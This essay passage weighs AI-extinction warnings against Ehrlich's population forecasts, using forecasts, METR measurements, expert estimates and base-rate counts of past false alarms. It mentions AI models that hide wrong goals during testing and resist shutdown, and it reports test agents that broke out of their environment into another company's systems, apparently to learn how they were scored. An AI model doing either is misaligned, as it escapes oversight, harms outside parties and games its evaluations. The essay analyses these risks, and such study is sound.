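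| Corrective feedback | Scarcity raises prices and harvests | Better AI speeds up AI research, and a capable system may resist correction | Yes, more than anything else |
| Deadline | The 1970s | Often 2027 to 2030, usually given as a probability | No, but it lets people check the claim |
| Who warns | Scientists and campaigners | Scientists, campaigners and the builders themselves | Indirectly, through what they know and what they want |
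| Expert agreement | Wide concern, little support for the forecast itself | Wide concern, estimates from under 1 per cent to a third or more | Somewhat |
| Severity | Hundreds of millions of deaths | Up to extinction | Somewhat, because extinction is harder to cause |
| Remedies | Fewer births, sometimes by force, and less food aid | A pause, control of AI chips, treaties | No |

Most of the similarities McKenzie finds are in tone. He adds that both men are too invested in their positions to question them, and that evil machines have been a stock plot for more than a century. All of this could be true even if Yudkowsky were right. Yudkowsky wants governments to track every sale of graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. These remedies are about as drastic as cutting off food to India, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real, because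 people propose drastic remedies for real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

The severity of a predicted disaster and the way it would happen affect how likely the prediction is to be true, and on both counts Ehrlich's warning was easier to believe than Yudkowsky's. Far more has to go wrong to kill everyone, including people on remote islands, than to kill a tenth of humanity. Famines had also happened many times before 1968, but no machine has ever taken control of a society from the people who built it.

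### Curves, models and company plans

Both warnings assume that a quantity that has been doubling will keep doubling until it causes disaster. Recht summarizes the AI version as the claim that AI systems' intelligence is growing exponentially and that, if this continues, everyone dies. Similar reasoning about technology has been wrong before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how in 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production to a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

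Most exponential growth stops because something runs out. Even Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machine and human intelligence to merge in the 2040s, accepts that any single technology grows quickly at first, then levels off. He thinks a new technology will take over each time. He may be right, but nobody can predict a successor from the growth curve of the present technology, just as nobody in 1968 could predict the coming harvests from a population chart.

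Recht also connects the two fears through their computer models. In his account, World3 backed Ehrlich's rough calculations with charts and numbers, and AI forecasters now use simulations to make an old kind of prophecy look scientific. The models do share a weakness. Decades of good fit could not test the collapse in World3, and early successes cannot test the catastrophe in *AI 2027* either. The scenario's fatal and hopeful endings share the same beginning, so it could be right about every advance up to the split and still be wrong about whether the machines turn on people.

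Recht calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". Readers are asked to be impressed by how much the scenarios got right. But Recht says they drew on conversations with engineers and executives' speeches, and that they predict the targets of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. If an architect's client announces a forty-floor tower and somebody then predicts forty floors, the finished tower doesn't prove that the predictor understands buildings.

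This is a good reason to give the forecasters less credit for their successes, but it does little to show that the fear is unfounded. A well-funded plan makes the predicted capability more likely, and Recht himself concludes that people should be scared of what the technologists want. He goes too far when he says that the companies want a machine god that will kill everyone or keep them as pets. The companies do say that they want to build superhuman systems, but the catastrophe in the warnings is an accident on the way to that goal, not part of any company's plan. His argument also points to a difference between the two cases. Ehrlich was predicting the choices of hundreds of millions of couples, which no company's board could reverse, whereas a few companies and governments could decide not to build a superhuman AI.

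### What happens as the danger gets closer

As famine approaches, food prices rise and farmers grow more, which makes famine less likely. Engineers call this negative feedback, the principle behind a thermostat. The fear of runaway AI is about positive feedback, in which each better AI system helps its makers develop the next one even faster. Researchers call the extreme form, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, recursive self-improvement.

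Whether this loop keeps speeding up depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new generation of AI, and each generation makes its researchers one and a half times as fast. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the gaps between generations shrink to 8 months, then a little over 5, then under 4, and an endless series of generations would fit into three years. If each generation takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the gap stays at 12 months. If each takes twice as much work, the gaps lengthen to 16 months and then 21, so AI research slows down even though AI is helping.

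McKenzie had something like this in mind when he accused Yudkowsky of ignoring diminishing returns to intelligence. A commenter replied that returns surely diminish somewhere, but that it would be odd if they did so just at the level of the cleverest humans. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on 20 watts, and computers have no such limits. That is a fair reason to think intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how hard that would be to achieve.

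The second part of the feared difference is that a capable AI might resist correction. Wheat breeders worked on a problem that could not deceive them, but an AI system with the wrong goals might conceal them during testing and later prevent people from switching it off. Its makers could not then learn from their mistakes in the usual way. If this is correct, it is the sort of critical difference that defeats an analogy. But it is a prediction about systems that nobody has built, so in Keynes's terms it belongs to the neutral analogy, and anyone who counts it as a known difference assumes part of what is in dispute.

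AI also has some corrective feedback. Customers don't want products that break into other companies' computers, and accidents frighten people before anything worse happens. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading companies to slow down together after several hacking incidents involving autonomous AI systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not. The need for joint action makes the problem more like atmospheric pollution than a food shortage. A farmer who sees a high price for wheat can plant more without asking his competitors, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead.

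### Warnings from the people who build it

Unlike Ehrlich, several of the people who warn about AI sell the thing they warn about, and critics find this suspicious. Luccioni and LaCroix think that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, and they point out that the executives who give the warnings also ask for huge investments, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the catastrophe a "science fictional storyline" that promotes the companies' products, as Wennerberg (2026) recounts in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, instead accuses some chief executives of wanting regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and free software.

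*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such promotion survives disappointment. Ordinary hype fades when the product arrives and is mediocre. "Deep hype" is the promise that civilisation will be transformed at some vague point in the future, which investors can hardly ever prove false. The paper is mainly about promises, but a threat with no date works the same way.

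The companies certainly have a financial interest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and that it was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. A sceptic can reasonably wait to see what a company gives up before believing that its fear is sincere.

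Marketing doesn't explain the fear as a whole very well, though. Yudkowsky has no AI product and wants the industry shut down. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in May 2023, the same month he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that outsiders often take talk of human-level AI for a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists treat it as "an entirely serious goal". Wennerberg finds the researchers' calm manner bizarre and suspects that some of them rather enjoy the idea of an apocalypse, but he too believes they mean what they say.

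Sincere people can be wrong, as Ehrlich was. The position of AI's builders gives outsiders a reason to discount what they say, but also a reason to listen, because the builders can see systems that the public can't. The sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the builders' word.

### Is chess a poor model of the real world?

In 2023, McKenzie made two claims about AI that can now be compared with later evidence. First, he objected to Yudkowsky's comparison of humanity fighting a superior AI to a ten-year-old playing a chess program. He wrote that chess has fixed rules and a small board, and that a computer can practise by playing millions of games against itself, but that the real world offers none of these advantages. Second, he denied that a superintelligent system was "anywhere close to being built".

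He was half right about chess. AI systems have since learned to do much work outside board games, above all in software. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out how long a task can take those people before a model's success rate drops to half. In METR's table of January 2026, this "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and more than three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

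METR's 16-hour figure is for tasks that the model still fails half the time, and METR has to choose tasks that it can score automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for neat problems and leaves out the messier ones found in real work. He compares such charts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI, in which the tasks that AI could complete were far shorter than the charts implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's curve would predict. McKenzie's point therefore still partly holds, because AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, which is also what made chess easy.

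In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and no rulebook covered it. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

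The incident is good evidence that present systems can pursue a goal in ways their makers do not intend and fail to contain. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were apparently trying to do well in a test and the episode did not threaten human survival. OpenAI took about a week to identify its agents as the likely source and move to contain them, a delay that would have mattered more with a more capable system.

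### Is a self-improving system close?

The second claim has held up less well, though the evidence is hard to interpret. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

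The estimate is very uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, programmers who write code 12 times as fast still have to wait for their company's experiments to finish.

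Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

The process was also not self-sustaining, because it still needed human researchers, who used AI mainly as an assistant. In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. This may already be changing. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist and a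 weak source, reports that in November OpenAI rated one of its new models "High" for self-improvement.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reason from METR's figures that if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless the companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it without any human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is generally alarmed about AI, is less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that others are overreacting.

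In late 2026, we can no longer rule out that a superhuman AI researcher is close, but it is too early to say that one is. Even if one arrives next year, it would confirm only the warning's claim about capability. People would still have to find out whether the system had the wrong goals and whether they could correct it.

### What experts estimate

The newest warnings are also the most extreme. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that misbehaving AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through accompanying wars and engineered diseases. Earlier that year, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within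 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

Older surveys gave lower figures. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,700 AI researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and the median answer gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2022 the forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, or about 0.005 per cent a year. Shlegeris's 20 per cent for a single year is about 4,000 times higher than that annual figure. He was counting much more than extinction and had seen four more years of progress, but these differences hardly account for a gap of that size.

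More technical knowledge may not resolve the disagreement among experts about AI. Fisher and Severini argue that experts disagree largely about history and the nature of technological change, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". The disagreement is a reason not to treat any single figure, whether 20 per cent or 0.38 per cent, as the scientific consensus.

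Many scientists shared the general worry about overpopulation, but few supported Ehrlich's forecast. Expert opinion on AI seems similar. Many researchers think AI carries a risk of extinction that they would not accept from any other technology, but only a minority think extinction is more likely than not. The two cases are therefore fairly close in expert agreement, and the resemblance counts mainly against the most confident warnings.

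### How many quiet years would refute the warning?

Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people admit that their reason for expecting it to end was wrong. McKenzie quotes him and says that anyone who predicts catastrophe should have to answer. It's a good question, and it's easy to answer for a forecast like Ehrlich's, because he gave a decade and a death rate that anyone could check every year.

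When a warning is given as a probability, how much quiet years count against it depends on the number. Suppose someone announces every January that there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe that year. If she is right, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. After 14 quiet years it is below 5 per cent, and she ought to give up the claim. (Shlegeris made his estimate for one particular year, so a quiet 2027 would count only mildly against him.) A risk of 10 per cent per decade is much harder to refute. Anyone who believes in it expects a quiet decade nine times out of ten, and it would take 29 quiet decades in a row, or nearly three centuries, to bring the chance below 5 per cent.

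The Yudkowsky claim that McKenzie quotes has an earlier deadline than that, since most American children conceived in 2022 will start kindergarten in the autumn of 2028. But McKenzie quotes only fragments, and "a fair chance" of living that long could mean 30 per cent or 60. If it means 50 per cent, Yudkowsky thought a healthy class of five-year-olds in 2028 was as likely as not, and seeing one would count against him far less than the 1970s counted against Ehrlich. A later remark, which is easy to confuse with this one, concerns jobs. According to the LessWrong thread *Would you have a baby in 2024*, Yudkowsky asked in December 2023 when the last person had been born who would ever be employable at intellectual work, and suggested 2016 or 2020. A child born in 2020 will not turn 18 until 2038.

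The steps before the catastrophe are easier to check, which is why *AI 2027* is useful to both sides. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it as a detailed, dated story and invited people to argue with it. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a fictional company automates most of its research and progresses ten times as fast by the middle of 2027, and misaligned superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

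Daniel Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which comes from a co-author of the scenario and so is not a neutral source, credits him with getting most of it right. It also lists errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

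On 12 February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the new scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that the measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. But in April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 followed a small change in August.

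The group has behaved better than Ehrlich did. It publishes its errors and has revised its dates in both directions, whereas he extended his deadline and kept saying that the basic message was correct. But forecasts that move by years within months also show how loosely the models constrain the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted to "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method, which relied on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon would make programmers unnecessary. In the same month, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration they now believe had happened by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high.

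Two predictions about AI will soon come due. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged about 6 per cent likely, though it gave the company some credit for making a prediction. The AI Futures Project's forecast runs to the end of that year. If the companies don't slow down and there is still nothing like a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028, the people who expected one should say they were wrong about the speed. They could still be right about the danger, but critics could fairly ask them for a new date.

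Critics should have to answer a version of Brand's question too. McKenzie called the warnings "utterly wrong" without naming anything that would change his mind. If only the catastrophe itself would convince a critic, nobody can usefully test the critic's view. Naam's position is easier to check because he makes a measurable claim, that the gap between the forecasts and real work inside AI companies is growing every month. OpenAI's and Google's next figures could contradict it.

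## What can be learned from counting past alarms

Showing that people who predict disaster are usually wrong requires a long list of cases, but most critics who claim this offer only one or two. Scott Alexander tried in a 2024 essay to work out why anyone finds this argument convincing.

### The coffeepocalypse

Alexander read an online thread arguing that because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe, AI would be safe too. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He compared it to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. But he kept hearing the argument from people he respected, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee, so he looked for an interpretation that made sense.

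It might be shorthand for a general rule. "Most technologies don't go wrong" would be a reasonable one, but overpopulation isn't a technology. "The world never ends" would be another, but Ehrlich didn't predict the end of the world. He predicted deaths on an enormous scale, and Alexander points out that such things happen, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and the AIDS epidemic. (He says that prophecies of these events came true, which seems generous in the case of the Black Death.)

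Another reading of the coffee story is that people have worried needlessly at least once, so they might be doing it again. Alexander replies that this only refutes someone who is completely certain of catastrophe, and hardly anyone is. He compares it to introducing a lottery winner to someone who doubts he will win, which wouldn't change that person's mind.

The coffee story might also work by reminding people of other foolish panics they know about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But most people also know of dangers that people ignored for too long. Alexander lists tobacco, leaded petrol, the opioid OxyContin and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War. A critic who relies on the reminder would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. He makes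 the same complaint about appeals to human bias, since anyone can answer a supposed bias towards fear with a supposed bias towards complacency.

Coffee could instead be one sample from the long record of past fears. The value of a sample as evidence depends on how it was chosen. Alexander imagines an evenly matched war between Russia and Ukraine, with a hundred factors that might decide the outcome. If a neutral observer picks one factor at random and finds that Russia has better tanks, that is slight evidence that Russia will win. If a supporter of Russia went looking for an advantage and found the tanks, that is almost no evidence, because he would have found some advantage anyway. Likewise, a critic who looks for a false alarm will find one whether false alarms make up 5 per cent of the record or 95 per cent.

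Alexander then noticed that he had once admired an argument of the same form by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warns about AI. Russell tells how, in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Russell uses the story against people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But scientists have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion, and Alexander admits that it is hard to say why Russell's story is a better argument than the coffee story.

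Coffee isn't a clear example of a false alarm. The rulers in the thread feared that people might plot revolution in coffee houses, and Alexander notes that people did so before both the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Whether coffee belongs on a list of false alarms depends on which alarm is meant.

### The rule of succession

These objections are strong against a single example but much weaker against a full count. If someone collected every serious alarm of the past and found that nearly all were false, that would be real evidence about the next one.

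The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much such a record is worth to a person who knows nothing else. If an event has happened in s out of n past cases, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to the record. With no real cases, the chance that an alarm is true is 1/2. After one false alarm it falls to 1/3, and after two to 1/4. After 26 false alarms and no true ones, it is 1/28, or about 3.6 per cent.

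A critic with a record like that would have a serious argument for the weak conclusion, that people should be more sceptical of the new warning, but would still be far from establishing the strong one, that the danger isn't real. By Laplace's rule, it would take 98 false alarms in a row to bring the chance that the new warning is true down to 1 per cent, and 998 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. Twenty-six cases are few enough that, if one alarm in ten were true, all 26 would still be false about 6 per cent of the time.

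The rule also assumes that every alarm, including the next one, has the same unknown chance of being true, and that the outcome of one does not affect another. Before seeing any cases, the person using the rule must regard every possible chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Someone who began by expecting one true alarm in a hundred, and held to this as firmly as if she had already seen a hundred cases, would end up at 1/126, or 0.8 per cent. The person using the rule must also know nothing about the new case except that it belongs with the old ones.

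Laplace recognized this last condition. He supposed that the sun had risen every day for five thousand years, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds were incomparably better for anyone who understood why the sun rises.

### Twenty-six alarms, all judged false

Two forecasting specialists, Kesten Green of the University of South Australia and Scott Armstrong of the University of Pennsylvania, examined 26 past alarms and judged that none of the forecasts behind them was accurate. They wanted to predict the outcome of the alarm over global warming from similar past alarms, so they searched the literature and asked experts for suggestions. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished manuscript, reports that they obtained 71 proposed analogies and kept 26. In each of the 26, somebody had forecast a human catastrophe caused by the effects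 of human activity on the physical environment. Experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast, and people had called for strong action. Governments had acted in 23 of the cases and, in Green and Armstrong's view, had done harm in 20.

Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) presented the list to a committee of the US Congress in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*. The list begins with Malthus and runs through Ehrlich, DDT, acid rain and mad cow disease to cancer from mobile phone towers. Green and Armstrong each scored the forecasts separately. An accurate forecast got +1, a forecast of a harm that turned out minor or non-existent got 0, and a forecast that was wrong about the direction of the effect got −1.

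The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but thought the execution "disturbingly flawed". He was familiar with two of the 26 cases, and in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* he disputed both scores. Green and Armstrong had given −1 to the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, which would mean that it prevents cancer. Gelman thought the score should be 0, because most experts believe wiring has no effect. Discover's *Annals of Amplification in Journalism* supports him by quoting the US National Academies, which found no conclusive and consistent evidence that electric and magnetic fields in homes cause cancer. The correction does not change the total, since the alarm was false on either score.

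Green and Armstrong also gave −1 to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. That score would mean that breathing radon saves lives, but Gelman, who had worked on radon for years, reports that experts blame it for several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. A commenter on his post argued that the score should be +1. With that single change, the record has one true alarm in 26, and Laplace's rule gives 2/28, or 7 per cent, twice the original figure.

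Gelman also questioned the claim that governments had intervened substantially against radon and done harm. The main American policy was to recommend that people test their houses, and he thought most observers would say it saved lives at a reasonable cost. The same commenter pointed out that Green and Armstrong's word was "substantive", not "substantial", and that some schools and military housing had been tested and repaired. So Gelman's criticism of the policy scores is weaker than his criticism of the forecast.

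Other entries on the list of failed alarms look more out of place than radon. They include lead in petrol, which damaged the brains of children around the world; asbestos, which causes lung cancer; the health effects of second-hand smoke; and the damage that CFCs, chemicals used in fridges and aerosols, did to the ozone layer before governments agreed to phase them out. If these four count as true alarms, along with radon, acid rain and mercury in fish, then seven of the 26 alarms were true, and the chance that the next one is true rises to 8/28, or 29 per cent.

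Green answered some of these objections in a column for The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. He wrote that all 26 alarms were false "either completely or to such an extent" that the remedy did far more harm than the supposed problem. But a remedy can do more harm than the problem even when the problem is real, so a bad remedy doesn't make an alarm false. On mercury, he argued that nearly three-quarters of Japanese women of childbearing age exceed the level that American officials consider risky, and that nobody has found the Japanese to be mentally deficient. That would be a fair reply to a prediction of widespread mental disability, but a comparison between whole nations could easily miss a loss of a point or two of IQ.

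The 26 cases also aren't independent. Three of them (Malthus, Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*) concern population and famine, and two concern the ozone layer. It is still too early to judge *The Limits to Growth*, and in 2011 it was too early to judge a 2008 alarm about a disease that can take decades to develop.

Green and Armstrong expected the alarm over global warming to fail like the others. Armstrong had offered the former vice-president Al Gore a ten-year bet that temperatures would stay closer to their 2007 level than to a projected rise of 0.03°C a year. Gore declined. In NASA's records 2024 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2007, slightly more than the projection implies, although 2024 was a hot year even by recent standards. On the case they chose as a test, Green and Armstrong have therefore been wrong so far, at least about whether the world would warm.

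### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Many environmental laws rest on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. Critics say that this leads to the regulation of risks that don't exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that the critics and other experts had named as examples, and checked each against later scientific reviews. Hansen and Tickner list a verdict on every case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

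| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the matter | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four accepted cases are saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu programme of 1976, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize because a crop disease might return. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats doesn't seem to operate in people.

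The count of four out of 88 is weaker evidence against the critics than it looks, because it depends largely on the definition. Hansen and Tickner accept a case only if regulators acted against the suspected risk and scientists now have "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not what the regulators suspected. A 1981 study linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, and later research mostly failed to confirm the link, but the scare doesn't count because no government restricted coffee. For the same reason, they exclude the fear that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, although that fear was false and led many British parents to leave their children unvaccinated.

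The definition suits the study's subject, whether regulators overreact, but not the question of how often alarms are true. For that question, most of the eleven unregulated alarms ought to count as false, though probably not all. One is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that many thousands of women blamed for infections and infertility. If all eleven are counted as false, the tally becomes 28 real dangers and 15 false alarms, with 45 cases set aside.

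In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) thought it an excellent idea to test the precautionary principle against its record, but complained that Hansen and colleagues counted risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, they treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact, or a statistical association as a cause. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false positives. The table gives him some support, since it lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

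The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, made a similar complaint in an article published by Cambridge Network. It objected that "high confidence" was Hansen and Tickner's own judgement, and that a scare campaigners are still promoting can't count as a false positive until a government gives in to them. It also wrongly accused the two researchers of treating it as undecided whether the measles vaccine causes autism. They say clearly that large studies found no link, and they exclude the case only because it didn't lead to regulation. Hansen and Tickner accept that their classification involves some subjective judgement and that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

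Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by people who were looking for overreaction. Such a list should contain more false alarms than a fair sample would, so it reflects poorly on those writers that 28 of their examples were real dangers, even if Cox is right about several of them. Because of the same bias, nobody can use the list to estimate what share of all alarms are true.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University had a better way of choosing cases. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, he took 31 warnings about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list that another researcher had published in 1977. This kept him from picking cases to suit his conclusion, and by then a generation of research had settled many of them. He judged that 18 warnings were valid and 13 were not.

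### Which cases belong together

Applied to these counts, Laplace's rule produces wildly different chances that the next alarm is true.

| Count | True | False | Chance that the next alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 26 | 4% |
| Mazur | 18 | 13 | 58% |
| Hansen and Tickner, real risks and false positives only | 28 | 4 | 85% |

Neither 85 per cent nor 4 per cent is usable as a forecast, given where the cases came from. Some of the difference comes from selection and some from scoring mistakes, but some would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Acid rain, for example, is a failed alarm in one study and a real risk in the other. Hansen and Tickner rely on a 1996 American government assessment, which found that most forests showed no known damage but that acid rain had harmed sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States. On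 that evidence, the alarm was correct if it meant that acid rain harms forests, but badly exaggerated if it meant that forests everywhere would die.

Choosing a class is also difficult because any case has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own base rate. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. The fear of AI belongs with predictions of human extinction, none of which has come true, although nobody would be left to record one that did. It also belongs with public fears about new technology, scientists' warnings about their own inventions, and encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, which have often gone badly for the less capable group. It doesn't obviously belong with Green and Armstrong's 26 cases, because their criteria cover only harm from human effects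 on the physical environment, which wouldn't include an AI turning on its makers.

Choosing a narrower class doesn't remove the difficulty. The class of all past alarms is large, but it includes cases like salmonella in eggs, which have little to do with superintelligent machines. "Warnings that a technology will escape its makers' control, given by the people who build it" is a much closer match, but it contains too few cases for a useful count. Gelman raised a related objection to the 26 alarms. He doubted that power lines and radon were comparable with global warming, because they could only ever have harmed a limited number of people. Radon is even less comparable with human extinction. Gelman did allow that researchers might learn something about large risks from small ones, if they explained how to get from one to the other.

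One way to choose is to ask which properties have been associated with true warnings. Mazur found that a warning was more likely to be valid if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from a government agency or a citizens' group. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to be valid than those that appeared amid other health scares. Heavily publicised warnings were true about as often as the rest. The study is small and covers health risks, but it gives some support to the view that McKenzie's comparisons of tone between Ehrlich and Yudkowsky are irrelevant. Mazur's pattern is hard to apply to AI, because the warnings come from university researchers, company executives and campaigners at once, in a very noisy public debate.

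### The dispute over the outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook in Israel. The members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman called the team's guess, which came from details of the project, the inside view. He called forecasting from similar cases, such as the other teams, the outside view.

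Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied the outside view to AI in 2008. He argued that the economy had grown at a fairly steady rate for long periods but had sped up enormously twice, with the arrival of farming and then of industry. If another such change followed the pattern, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling within weeks or months. Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause of such a change. His example shows that the outside view can lead to extraordinary forecasts.

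Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter on their shared blog later that year. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that a single project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson answered that in past transitions, new methods had spread and many people had shared in the growth. Yudkowsky objected that two or three transitions, each with a different cause, were a poor guide to a machine that could redesign its own mind.

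In 2010 Yudkowsky argued that the outside view is reliable when the new case closely resembles past ones, as when students guess when they will finish an essay, but unreliable when the new case has a different causal structure. He also complained that people use it to end conversations. One person says AI belongs with failed prophecies of a new world, another says it belongs with the rise of human intelligence, and neither has any reason to keep listening. People in this debate call this "reference class tennis".

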